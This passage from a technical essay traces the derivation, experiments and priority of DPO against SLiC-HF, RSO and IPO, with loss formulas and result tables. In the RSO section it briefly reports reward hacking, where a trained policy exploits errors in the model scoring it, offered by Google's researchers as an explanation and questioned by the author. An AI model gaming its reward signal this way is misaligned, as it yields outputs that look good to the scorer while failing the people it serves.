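Replacing a free-standing reward model with a log-ratio might seem to restrict the preferences that the method can learn. Theorem 1 of the DPO paper rules this out. It treats two rewards as equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, since such rewards predict the same human choices and lead to the same best policy. The theorem then states that every class of equivalent rewards contains one that equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio between some policy $\pi$ and the reference model, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. The proof takes any reward in the class, subtracts $\beta\log Z(x)$ from it, and applies the formula from the previous step. A further proposition shows that each class contains only one reward of this form.

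Conversely, any policy is optimal for the reward given by its own log-ratio, which *PILAF* (2025), a paper on how to choose answers for annotators to compare, calls a key insight of DPO. In this sense, a language model is "secretly a reward model", as DPO's subtitle puts it. Being optimal for the implied reward therefore doesn't show that a policy is good. An untrained copy of the reference model, for example, is optimal for a reward of zero on every answer. The implied reward is useful only if it matches what people prefer, which depends on the data and the training.

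The theorem guarantees that a suitable distribution $\pi$ exists, but a particular neural network may be unable to represent it, and gradient descent may fail to find it. The theorem also assumes that a single reward function underlies the preferences. If people tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward function can reproduce their choices, a limitation DPO inherits from Bradley-Terry. Finally, the theorem does not cover limited data, on which DPO can overfit. DeepMind designed IPO to correct this weakness.

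These limits also qualify the paper's claim that DPO optimises the RLHF objective "exactly". With no restriction on the reward or the policy, minimising the DPO loss has the same solution as fitting a reward to the pairs and then finding the best policy for it. But real networks have to generalise from the answers in the dataset to those outside it, and a reward model and a policy can generalise differently. Rafailov and colleagues list the comparison between the two among their questions for future work.

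A 2023 review for the German institute appliedAI gives an intuitive reason why training without sampling can replace reinforcement learning here. The answers sampled during RLHF come from the model being trained, and their scores come from a reward model fitted to the original preferences, so this stage adds no new human judgement. This is a good argument about the preference labels, but PPO also benefits from prompts whose answers nobody has compared. In the summarisation experiment, only PPO used such prompts.

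The derivation also suggests why PPO can be unstable. Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the reward would leave the best policy unchanged but make PPO's updates less noisy. Since $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, developers train a value model to estimate a similar quantity, or use the reward of a human-written answer instead. DPO's implied reward already omits this term.

### The experiments

The first experiment tested the mathematical claim most directly. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-2-large continue the opening words of IMDb film reviews, aiming for positive reviews, and used an existing sentiment classifier as the true reward. They generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings with the fine-tuned model, then used the classifier's scores to form six preference pairs per opening. Since they knew the true reward, they could plot the reward each method achieved against its KL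 divergence from the reference model. They did this across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, measuring each policy every 100 steps.

DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat PPO even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores instead of a learned reward model's. In theory, that version of PPO should do at least as well as DPO, because it maximises the true reward while DPO learns only from comparisons. Since it did worse, PPO must have fallen short of the optimum of its own objective. The experiment is therefore good evidence that DPO is easier to optimise, at least against the two PPO implementations the team tried, one from a public library and one they had tuned themselves.

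For summarisation they used the Reddit TL;DR posts and the same OpenAI comparisons that the SLiC-HF team had used twelve days earlier. All methods started from a version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human-written summaries. The team barely tuned $\beta$ for DPO. They used GPT-4 to compare each method's summaries with the reference summaries. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. As the temperature rose, PPO's win rate could drop to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less.

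The team also asked people to compare summaries, because a language model is a questionable judge. In 272 judgements, the raters preferred DPO's summary (at a temperature of 0.25) to PPO's (at 0) 58% of the time. The margin of error would be about six percentage points either way if all the judgements were independent, but it is somewhat larger because most pairs had two raters. The raters were 25 volunteers, nearly all current or recent Stanford students with a technical background.

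GPT-4's verdict depended on how the prompt was worded. When asked only which summary covered the important points better, it chose DPO's over PPO's 47% of the time. When asked to consider conciseness as well, it chose DPO's 54% of the time. The team used the second prompt for its main results because, with the first, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. With the second prompt, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters in 67% of cases, about as often as the raters agreed with each other (65%). The choice was reasonable, but a result only four points above 50% is not secure when it depends on the prompt.

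Neither method's preference training included news articles. On these, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the human-written ones 36% of the time, and PPO's 26% of the time. DPO's lead was larger than on the Reddit posts, although PPO had trained on more prompts.

The last test used Anthropic's dataset of 170,000 conversations with an assistant. The model behind the original answers was not available, so the team made its own reference model by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B on the preferred answers. DPO was the only computationally efficient method whose answers GPT-4 judged better than the preferred answers in the dataset. It did about as well as generating 128 answers and letting a reward model pick the best, which is far too slow for ordinary use. The test had no adequate comparison with PPO, because the team could not find settings under which a PPO model released by others beat the untuned Pythia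 model. They used the best-of-128 method as a rough substitute for PPO.

The appliedAI reviewer found the premise very appealing but the experiments "a bit underwhelming" for such strong claims, and guessed that time and cost had kept them small. That seems fair, since no model had more than 6 billion parameters and only the summarisation task compared DPO directly with PPO on human preferences. The experiments showed that the new loss worked and could compete with PPO at this scale.

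### Whether anyone had done it before

The same reviewer was "amazed" that apparently nobody had done such a simple calculation before. Rafailov and colleagues claim novelty on the same point. In the abstract of the full paper, they claim a new parameterisation of the reward model, and in the abstract for a 2023 ICML conference workshop, they describe their advance as using a mapping between rewards and optimal policies. Three earlier works on robots and other control problems come close to this step.

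The oldest dates from June 2021. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, dealt with imitation, in which a system learns from recordings of an expert. Many earlier methods trained a reward function and a policy against each other, which was often unstable. *IQ-Learn* replaces both with a single Q-function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The policy follows from it as $\pi(a\mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a))/Z_s$. The reward also follows:

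$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big]$$

Here $V(s')$ is the value of the next situation and $\gamma$ is a discount on future rewards. One trained function thus contains both a policy and a reward, which is DPO's central idea in another setting. Stefano Ermon of Stanford co-wrote both papers. But *IQ-Learn* uses demonstrations, not comparisons between two behaviours. It therefore lacks the Bradley-Terry subtraction that removes the normalising term in DPO, and has to compute or estimate that term.

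In January 2023 a group at Seoul National University and the Korean company NAVER posted a method with almost the same name as DPO. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, trained simulated robots on human choices between two short clips of movement. They measured the distance $d$ between the actions in a clip and the actions the policy would take in the same situations. In its basic form the loss on a pair works out as

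$$-\log\sigma\big(d(\pi, y_l) - d(\pi, y_w)\big)$$

where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are now the preferred and rejected clips. This is a logistic loss on a preference pair, applied directly to a policy, four months before DPO. Even the drift that troubled earlier work on language models turns up. The loss stays the same if the policy moves equally far away from both clips, so An and colleagues scaled down the rejected clip's distance to discourage this.

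The method still lacks what is distinctive about DPO, because An and colleagues chose the distance as a sensible measure of closeness and did not derive it from a reward or from the RLHF objective. It also has no reference model, so the comparison resembles a likelihood margin more than a reference-corrected one. They also trained a separate network to predict human choices and used it to label more pairs of clips. On six simulated walking and hopping tasks, their policies averaged 78.8 points, against 67.8 for the best rival trained on the same preferences.

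A later revision of the paper reports a preliminary test on a language model, with a win rate of 69.7% in human evaluation, compared with 66.7% for PPO. That revision already cites DPO as concurrent work, so the test isn't evidence of what the group had tried by January.

The closest precedent also came from Stanford, only days before DPO. In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) worked with a KL-penalised objective like that of RLHF. They took the formula by which *IQ-Learn* obtains a reward from a Q-function and put it into the Bradley-Terry model, so the Q-function could learn from preference pairs without a separate reward network. On robot tasks, the method performed about as well as training with a reward network and used 278,537 parameters instead of 348,426. A larger transformer-based method used 2.9 million. Hejna and Sadigh remarked that removing the reward model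 would be even more attractive for large language models, but left that to future work.

In an appendix they call DPO a special case of their method, for problems in which each episode consists of a single action. A language model's whole answer can count as that action. The algebra is correct, but the appendix cites DPO, so it must have been written later, and it borrows the step of writing the reward in terms of the language model. With a single action there is no next situation, so the formula above reduces to $r = Q$. Training the Q-function on preference pairs then amounts to fitting an ordinary reward model, and a second stage has to extract a policy from it by weighted regression. To get DPO, one must also write $Q$ as the policy's log-ratio plus a normalising term, which then cancels. The appendix does this, but the method as they first described it trains the Q-function directly.

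The two groups also differed in how they handled the freedom to shift all rewards by the same amount. Hejna and Sadigh treated it as an ambiguity and removed it with a penalty on large rewards. Without the penalty, their score on one hopping task fell from 73.6 to 10.4. DPO relies on this freedom to make $Z(x)$ drop out.

None of the three had written the reward as a policy's log-ratio and used a preference pair to cancel the normalising term. DPO's key step therefore appears to be new, although it was a short one from existing ideas. Inverse preference learning and DPO are best seen as related inventions made in parallel. Hejna and Sadigh thank two of the *IQ-Learn* team for discussions but name no one from the DPO group, and the two papers appeared only days apart, too close together for either to build on the other. Informal contact within the university is possible. By October 2023, Hejna,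 Sadigh, Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, who had supervised the DPO work, had co-authored another paper on learning from preferences.

### The authors' account of how they got there

The DPO paper ends by listing each author's contributions, which partly shows how they arrived at the method. Rafael Rafailov proposed using "autoregressive reward models" in discussions with Eric Mitchell, then derived the DPO objective and proved the theorem. Archit Sharma started the discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO and wrote the first analysis connecting DPO with weighted regression and unlikelihood training. Mitchell wrote the first implementation and ran the first experiments. Finn, Ermon and Christopher Manning supervised the research and suggested ideas.

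Both starting points fit the derivation. An autoregressive reward model scores an answer token by token, as a language model assigns probabilities. DPO's implied reward has this form, since the log-ratio for a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. In weighted regression, the tradition of Peters and Schaal, a policy learns by supervised training on examples weighted by the exponential of their reward. The closed form comes from the same tradition. The group plausibly had this formula from its search for a replacement for PPO, and Rafailov's interest in language models as reward functions may have led them to solve it for the reward. The statement is brief and gives no dates, so the order of events remains a guess. Nothing in it suggests that the group reached DPO through likelihood calibration, and the paper never mentions SLiC.

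Rafailov and Finn returned to the subject in April 2024 with *From r to Q*, on which Hejna was joint first author (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024). *From r to Q* describes the closed form as well known and traces it to 2008 work on inverse reinforcement learning. It credits *IQ-Learn* with first using the mapping between Q-functions and rewards, and Hejna and Sadigh with applying it to human preferences, but notes that both methods still needed a reinforcement learning loop. These credits are part of the 2024 paper's argument and don't establish that *IQ-Learn* inspired DPO in 2023.

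The new argument treats each token as a separate action, whereas the original derivation treated the whole answer as one. The language model's raw scores for the next token then act as a Q-function. Adding up the token rewards over an answer leaves one unknown term, the value of the starting point. Both answers share a prompt, so this term is the same for both and cancels, as $Z(x)$ did, leaving the DPO loss. The Stanford group first derived this loss from the closed form for whole answers, but it can also be derived using Q-functions, which Hejna and Sadigh had been working with.

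## Whether SLiC-HF and DPO are one invention

Google was first by release date, and Lambert acknowledges in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that SLiC-HF "technically" came out earlier. The NeurIPS deadline is further evidence that the Stanford group did not copy it. NeurIPS, which accepted DPO, closed its 2023 call for papers on 17 May, the day Google's team submitted SLiC-HF to arXiv. The Stanford group must therefore have had a complete paper before it could read SLiC-HF.

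That leaves possible influence from the original SLiC, and the question of whether the two groups had found the same thing.

### What the two groups wrote about each other

SLiC-HF came out too early to cite DPO. The first version of DPO, by Rafailov and colleagues, lists 45 references, but not SLiC, SLiC-HF or RRHF. A revision posted on 13 December 2023 added four more: two on the closed form for the best policy, the unlikelihood paper by Welleck and colleagues, and a 2016 paper on summarisation. By then SLiC-HF had been public for almost seven months, and Google's RSO paper, which compares SLiC with DPO in detail, for three. The July 2024 version of DPO still does not cite SLiC, SLiC-HF or RRHF.

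The gap affects how DPO looks beside earlier work. In the introduction, Rafailov and colleagues describe existing methods as training a reward model on the preferences and then training a policy on the reward, but SLiC-HF-direct had already skipped the reward model. The paper claims to offer a "theoretically-justified" way to do without reinforcement learning, not the first way, and that narrower claim is compatible with SLiC-HF.

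The "unlikelihood" baseline in DPO's experiments gives every pair the same weight. SLiC-HF's calibration loss has the same gradient until the likelihood margin reaches $\delta$, where the gradient becomes zero. The baseline is therefore SLiC-HF-direct without this stopping point or the cross-entropy term, the two features that keep the model from drifting. Its collapse into repeated words is not evidence of how SLiC-HF would have done on the same pairs.

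The missing citations don't show whether the Stanford group knew of Google's work. The reference list also omits *IQ-Learn*, although Stefano Ermon co-wrote both that paper and DPO, so a missing work may still have been known to the group. The list leaves out work from outside Google too, including BRIO, the CRINGE loss and the 2017 Facebook paper on ranking losses, but it has several papers on reinforcement learning for summarisation and on learning from preferences in robotics. The group seems to have come from reinforcement learning and not to have followed the research on ranking texts by likelihood.

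The conference deadline and the derivation, which doesn't depend on SLiC, are better evidence of independence. By December 2023 the DPO group had very probably heard of SLiC-HF, and a citation would have taken one line. Its absence from the later reference lists is a matter of courtesy and has no bearing on how the group reached the method in May.

### The losses term by term

SLiC-HF-direct and DPO both train on human preference pairs, and both compare the probabilities of whole answers. The gradient of SLiC-HF's calibration loss on one pair is

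$$-\,\mathbf{1}[m_\theta<\delta]\;\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[m_\theta<\delta]$ is 1 while the likelihood margin is below $\delta$ and 0 after that. DPO's gradient has the same bracket, with $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}}))$ in front of it. Both losses therefore change the weights in the same direction on any given pair. They differ in how strongly they do so and in when they stop.

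| Component | SLiC-HF-direct | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Human preference pairs | Human preference pairs |
| Quantity in the loss | Likelihood margin, $m_\theta$ | Reference-corrected margin, $m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}}$ |
| Shape of the penalty | Hinge | Logistic |
| End of training on a pair | Abrupt, at $m_\theta=\delta$ | Gradual, never quite complete |
| What keeps the policy near its start | Cross-entropy on a reference text | The reference model inside the loss |
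| Networks needed | One | Two |
| Where the formula comes from | Ranking losses for translation and summarisation | The RLHF objective and the Bradley-Terry model |

The correction for the reference model makes the most visible difference. Suppose the reference model gives log-probabilities of −30 for the preferred answer and −20 for the rejected one, and training has moved the policy to −28 and −21. The likelihood margin is −7, so the policy still makes the rejected answer about 1,100 times as probable as the preferred one. With $\delta$ at 1, SLiC-HF's calibration loss is $1-(-7)=8$, and it stays above zero until the preferred answer is about 2.7 times as probable as the rejected one.

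Under DPO the same pair has a reference-corrected margin of $-7-(-10)=3$. With $\beta=0.1$, the implied probability of the human choice is 57.4%, the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.554, and the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.43. The DPO loss therefore treats the pair as partly learned, even though the policy still gives the rejected answer a higher probability.

If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the reference model would favour the preferred answer by a margin of 10 from the start. SLiC-HF's calibration loss would be zero, and the pair would have no effect on training unless the margin later fell below 1. DPO would initially give this pair the same weight as every other, with a loss of 0.693, and would widen the margin further. SLiC-HF therefore concentrates on pairs that the starting model gets wrong or nearly wrong.

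There is a simple way to see what the correction does to a hinge loss. The reference model is frozen, so $m_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed number for each pair, and

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})\big)=\max\big(0,\;(\delta+m_{\text{ref}})-m_\theta\big)$$

The correction gives each pair its own threshold instead of using one for the whole dataset. In the worked example, the threshold drops from 1 to −9, which the policy already exceeds, so a corrected hinge loss would be zero.

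The shape of the penalty matters less in this example, but it does matter when annotators disagree. Suppose that many people judge the same pair and 60% of them prefer answer A. For this pair alone, the average DPO loss is lowest at a reference-corrected margin of $\log(0.6/0.4)/\beta$, which is about 4 when $\beta$ is 0.1. If 95% prefer A, the best margin is about 29. The average hinge loss is lowest at a margin of $\delta$ in both cases. A model trained with a hinge loss can therefore learn which answer most people prefer, but not how large the majority is. DPO needs the strength of the preference to recover the policy that RLHF aims for. Most datasets have only one or a few judgements per pair, so the effect may be much smaller in practice.

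### How the SLiC-HF team read DPO

In the RSO paper of September 2023, Liu and colleagues on the Google team treat preference training as classifying which of two answers a person preferred. Two standard classifiers differ mainly in their loss. Logistic regression turns a score into a probability and uses the logistic loss, while a support vector machine (SVM) uses the hinge loss.

On this reading DPO is a logistic regression whose score is a multiple of the reference-corrected margin. SLiC is "almost" an SVM. The "almost" covers its cross-entropy term and the knockout tournament that ranks its candidate answers. SLiC's score is a multiple of the likelihood margin, without the reference model, and Liu and colleagues add the correction in a new loss:

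$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge-norm}}=\max\big(0,\;1-\gamma\,(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The setting $\gamma$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in DPO, and $1/\gamma$ is the lead that the preferred answer must gain over its starting position. Google's researchers call this loss "hinge-norm" because it normalises each probability by dividing it by the reference model's. The formula printed as the "SLiC-HF loss" in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* has this form. The impression that SLiC-HF and DPO were always one method with two penalties therefore comes partly from a loss that Google's researchers wrote after reading DPO.

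All six SLiC-HF authors signed the paper, so it also records their view of the rival method. They credit DPO with analysing the RLHF objective and concede that SLiC and RRHF "lack theoretical understanding", although they had an obvious interest in presenting DPO as a variant of their own method. They describe hinge-norm as an improvement to SLiC that makes it the SVM counterpart of DPO, openly acknowledging that the correction came from Stanford. Their criticism of DPO concerns its training data, and they don't claim that DPO derives from SLiC.

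### Where the pairs should come from

DPO's loss is meant to estimate the optimal policy under the RLHF objective, so Liu and colleagues argue that the preference pairs should be sampled from that policy. That policy isn't available before training, so the pairs usually come from other sources. In its experiments on human preferences, the Stanford group used existing comparisons of other models' answers, while SLiC-HF's sample-rank version uses answers from the SFT model.

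RSO, short for statistical rejection sampling optimisation, approximates the missing samples in four steps:

1. A ranking model learns from human comparisons. Google's version, with 11 billion parameters, agreed with people on 73% of held-out summary pairs and 70% of dialogue pairs.
2. The SFT model writes 64 answers to each prompt. The ranking model compares each with a baseline answer whose reward is set at 0. If it gives an answer a probability $p$ of beating the baseline, that answer's reward is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
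3. The procedure accepts each answer with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward among the answers still available, and continues until it has eight.
4. The ranking model labels pairs of accepted answers, and the policy trains on them with one of the losses above.

With $\beta$ at 0.5, the value that worked best, an answer whose reward is 1 below the maximum has a 13.5% chance of acceptance on each try. When $\beta$ is very large, the rule accepts every answer, which is the same as ordinary sampling from the SFT model. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it accepts only the highest-scoring answers, and the result depends entirely on the ranking model. The acceptance rule comes from the closed form at the start of DPO's derivation, in which the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$.

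Liu and colleagues overstate the theoretical case when they write that maximum-likelihood estimation *requires* pairs from the best policy. As they note, the formula for the preference probability doesn't depend on where the two answers came from. With unlimited data covering every possible answer, and a network flexible enough to fit it, pairs from any source would lead to the same policy. Their argument is sound as a point about efficiency, though, because real datasets are small and a model learns most about the kinds of answer it trains on.

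The source of the preference data doesn't separate SLiC-HF from DPO, because both can train on existing human comparisons or on fresh samples. Zhao and colleagues at Google were ahead on this practical question, though. In the SLiC-HF paper, they had already warned that the human-labelled answers might differ greatly from what the SFT model writes, and had tested an alternative. Rafailov and colleagues recommended collecting new comparisons of the reference model's own answers, but they reused public datasets to save the expense.

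### What changed when Google swapped the parts

The RSO experiments cross three losses with three sources of pairs, so we can move from SLiC to DPO one change at a time. Liu and colleagues trained policies with 770 million parameters on the Reddit TL;DR posts and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue dataset. PaLM 2-L, a large Google language model, compared the policies' outputs with the texts used for supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the share of comparisons that each policy won.

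| Task and source of pairs | Hinge, no correction (SLiC) | Hinge with correction | Logistic with correction (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, human comparisons | 60.5% | 66.6% | 67.7% |
| Reddit, SFT samples | 67.3% | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| Reddit, rejection sampling | 69.3% | 70.8% | 71.9% |
| Dialogue, human comparisons | 15.7% | 22.9% | 24.0% |
| Dialogue, SFT samples | 30.7% | 36.0% | 39.6% |
| Dialogue, rejection sampling | 32.6% | 38.6% | 41.0% |

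With human comparisons, adding the reference correction to the hinge loss gained 6.1 percentage points on Reddit and 7.2 in dialogue. Replacing the hinge loss with a logistic loss then gained another 1.1 points on each task. The correction also gained more than the switch to a logistic loss in the other four rows. By this measure, the reference model is a more important difference between SLiC and DPO than the choice of hinge or logistic loss.

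The source of the pairs could matter more than either. In dialogue, replacing human comparisons with SFT samples raised the result of DPO's loss by 15.6 points, and rejection sampling added another 1.4. Some of RSO's advantage on Reddit may come from generating more candidates, since it draws 64 answers to keep eight. Training on all 64 SFT samples, ranked by SLiC-HF's knockout procedure, gave a win rate of 71.1%, close to RSO's 71.9%.

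Other measures complicate the Reddit result. By the ranking model's scores, the uncorrected hinge loss trained on human comparisons did best, with 86.9% against 83.9% for the corrected hinge and 84.4% for DPO. It also came first when scored by a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons. Liu and colleagues see this as reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the model that scores it. That explanation is a little strained for the human-comparison row, where the ranking model supplied no training labels and only helped to choose the checkpoint. The dialogue results are more consistent. All three automatic judges rated the corrected hinge well above the uncorrected one when both were trained on human comparisons.

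The "SLiC" in these tests also differs from the method of May 2023. Liu and colleagues left out the cross-entropy term, having found that it made no significant difference, and dropped the knockout ranking from the main experiments. They call both changes tiny. A less conspicuous change is to the required lead: they set $\gamma$ to 0.05, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of 20, whereas SLiC-HF had used a $\delta$ of 1. On the worked pair above, the uncorrected loss would reach zero only once the preferred answer's log-probability was 20 higher than the rejected one's, compared with 1 higher in the original SLiC-HF. Some of the gain credited to the correction might therefore disappear if $\delta$ were chosen for the uncorrected loss.

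The human evaluation, in which 47 raters compared policies trained on the three sources of pairs, did not settle the matter either. With the logistic loss, raters chose the rejection-sampling policy's answer in 48% of the Reddit cases and ordinary DPO's in 21%. In dialogue, the figures were 31% and 15%. The corrected hinge produced a similar pattern, and Liu and colleagues found no clear winner between the two corrected losses. They did not include the uncorrected hinge in this evaluation, so it provides no evidence on the feature that separates the original SLiC-HF from DPO.

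### One idea with two losses, or two results

The case for a single invention is that developers use both methods in the same way. They take a set of human preference pairs and raise the log-probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without needing a reward model or reinforcement learning. If that is the invention, SLiC-HF-direct was the first published version for language models. Replacing a hinge loss with a logistic loss is a routine choice in machine learning, and it changed little in Google's own tests.

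But that swap alone doesn't turn SLiC-HF into DPO, because the resulting loss, $-\log\sigma(m_\theta)$, has no reference model. Adding one to the comparison looks like a small change, but the SLiC team had gone without it in two papers. Their 2022 recipe even kept a frozen copy of the starting model for its KL penalty, so they could easily have computed the necessary probabilities. They put the frozen model inside the comparison only after Rafailov and colleagues gave a reason to.

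The derivation is itself a further result. It identifies the policy that DPO's loss would reach under ideal conditions, ties $\beta$ to the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF, and shows that the log-ratio of two language models can serve as a reward. None of this follows from SLiC-HF's formula, whose $\delta$ and $\lambda$ developers tune by trial. The two groups' own claims reflect the difference, since Zhao and colleagues presented a method that needed less computation, while Rafailov and colleagues presented a mapping between rewards and optimal policies.

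SLiC-HF and DPO are best described as two independent inventions that overlap. DPO is not a reformulation of SLiC-HF, because their gradients differ in strength on most pairs, and one can be zero when the other is not. It isn't an extension either, because the Stanford team behind DPO didn't start from SLiC-HF. SLiC-HF has priority for training a language model directly on human preference pairs with a ranking loss, and DPO has priority for the reference-corrected loss and its derivation from RLHF. How much the reference correction helps in practice is less certain, particularly since ORPO and SimPO later did without a reference model, but Stanford's priority for the derivation doesn't depend on that.

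Either group may have had its idea well before May 2023, and large laboratories in particular do much work that they never publish. Undated internal work can't settle who was first, because outsiders can't check when it happened or whether it contained the decisive step. A dated draft or a record of submitted code could change the account of who thought of what, but not of which method other researchers could first read and use.

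## DeepMind's IPO: a general objective and a squared loss

The Stanford group never cited SLiC-HF, but in October 2023 Azar and colleagues at DeepMind cited both SLiC-HF and DPO, crediting them together with showing that a policy can learn from human preferences without a reward model. Their analysis concentrates on DPO, which they found could overfit when the recorded preferences are unanimous. They traced this weakness to an objective that DPO shares with RLHF. They changed that objective to derive identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses a squared loss instead of DPO's logistic loss.

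### A general objective

For each prompt, imagine a contest between an answer $y$ from the policy and an answer $y'$ from $\mu$, the source of the answers in the dataset. The general objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\mu}\Big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\Big]-\tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $P(y\succ y'\mid x)$ is the true probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$, with no assumed model of how preferences arise. $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function, and it determines how much each value of that probability contributes to the objective. The parameter $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, as $\beta$ does in RLHF. Azar and colleagues call the scheme Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO.

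RLHF and DPO correspond to $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of $y$ beating $y'$ equal $r(x,y)-r(x,y')$. Averaging over $y'$ gives $r(x,y)$ minus a term that is the same for every $y$. RLHF maximises this average under the KL penalty, and DPO has the same optimal policy.

Log-odds give great weight to changes near unanimity. A rise in support from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 91%, and Azar and colleagues suggest this may be undesirable.

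### When one answer always wins

Suppose that everyone prefers answer A to answer B. The Bradley-Terry model can match this only with an infinite difference in reward, and the best policy then gives B a probability of zero, however large $\tau$ is. The DPO loss leads to the same result because it keeps falling as the reference-corrected margin grows. A larger $\beta$ brings the loss close to zero at a smaller margin, but the loss has no minimum at a finite margin for any $\beta$. So the setting meant to keep the policy near the reference model doesn't affect the optimum for this pair.

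The recorded choices for a pair are often unanimous even though people seldom are. If 80% of people prefer A, three independent annotators will all choose A about 51% of the time, and with only one annotator per pair the record is always unanimous.

RLHF fits its reward model with the same logistic loss, so in principle it has the same problem. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice the reward model underfits, which keeps its rewards finite and lets the KL penalty restrain the policy. DPO skips the reward model and so loses this accidental safeguard. Azar and colleagues accept that developers can also limit the problem by stopping training early. A real network shares its weights across all the pairs, so it can't widen each margin independently.

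### From the identity function to a squared loss

IPO sets $\Psi(q)=q$, so the policy maximises its average win rate against the dataset's answers, minus the KL penalty. This amounts to RLHF with the reward $P(y\succ\mu)$, the probability that $y$ beats a random answer from $\mu$. The reward can't exceed 1, so the penalty always matters.

The next steps follow DPO. The closed form for the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{P(y\succ\mu)/\tau}$, and comparing two answers removes the normalising term. If $m^*$ is the likelihood margin of the best policy, then

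$$m^*-m_{\text{ref}}=\frac{P(y_w\succ\mu)-P(y_l\succ\mu)}{\tau}$$

At this point, Rafailov and colleagues put their margin into the Bradley-Terry model, while Azar and colleagues minimise the squared difference between the two sides of the equation. The win rates on the right are unknown, but the dataset records which answer won each comparison. Azar and colleagues prove that, if both answers come independently from $\mu$, replacing the difference in win rates with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss changes the average loss only by a constant.

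Each pair then enters the loss twice, once in each order. With $h$ for the reference-corrected margin, the two terms are $(h-1/\tau)^2$ and $h^2$. Their average is lowest halfway between $1/\tau$ and 0, so apart from a constant the loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(m_\theta-m_{\text{ref}}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

When $\tau$ is 0.1, the target margin is 5. The pair from the first section has a reference-corrected margin of exactly 5, so its IPO loss is zero. Its DPO loss, with $\beta$ at 0.1, is still 0.474, and training would continue to widen the margin. At a margin of 20, the IPO loss would be 225 and its gradient would reduce the margin, whereas a hinge loss would leave it unchanged.

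*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for setting one target for every pair, whether the better answer is far superior or barely so. The criticism is fair when each pair has one label, but DPO then also has a uniform target, at infinity. If many people judge the same pair, both methods respond to the size of the majority:

| Share of people preferring A | Best DPO margin ($\beta=0.1$) | Best IPO margin ($\tau=0.1$) |
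|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 95% | 29.4 | 4.5 |
| 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

The difference also appears in training. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO's margin was 1,540 after 2,000 steps, while IPO's fluctuated near the predicted 5. This confirms the mechanism, but a wide margin doesn't by itself mean that a model's answers are bad.

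Azar and colleagues also claim that IPO avoids replacing comparisons with a score for each answer. This is only partly true, since $P(y\succ\mu)$ is itself such a score. But IPO doesn't assume that the scores explain the individual comparisons. Its score is an average, which exists whatever people's preferences are. For example, if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal majorities, and $\mu$ draws all three equally often, all three get the same score even though people have a preference within each pair.

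The loss is guaranteed to have a single best policy only if the dataset's source can produce every answer that the reference model can. In an appendix, Azar and colleagues give an example in which one of three possible answers never appears in the data, and they find infinitely many solutions. A language model's dataset covers a tiny fraction of the possible answers. The target margin also doesn't fix the individual probabilities of the two answers in a pair, so the drift that affected SLiC-HF and DPO remains possible.

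### Tests on three and four answers

The experiments in the IPO paper use bandit problems, in which a policy chooses repeatedly from a short list of options without a prompt, and involve no language model. In one test, the reference policy picks each of the options A, B and C a third of the time, and the dataset holds three comparisons: A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. After 18,000 updates to a policy with three adjustable numbers, DPO chose A almost every time at every value of $\tau$ tested, while IPO stayed closer to the reference policy as $\tau$ rose.

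Another test concerns an option that never wins a comparison. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drives its probability to zero at every $\tau$, whereas with IPO the result depends on $\tau$. They consider this case more common in real data, where many answers appear only once. The dataset printed for the test is probably a misprint, because A and B beat each other once and C is missing, so nothing in it would lead either method to eliminate an option. The general point still follows from the loss.

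The last test has four options and some circular preferences. Option 4 beats each of the others 75% of the time. Option 1 beats option 2 99% of the time but loses to each of the other two 75% of the time. At $\tau=0.1$, IPO favoured option 4 and DPO favoured option 1, a difference Azar and colleagues attribute to option 1's 99% win rate over option 2. Their explanation is incomplete, because if every pair is equally common, fitting the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by average win rate, and DPO's optimum would also favour option 4. The result must depend on how they sampled the pairs or on another detail of the set-up.

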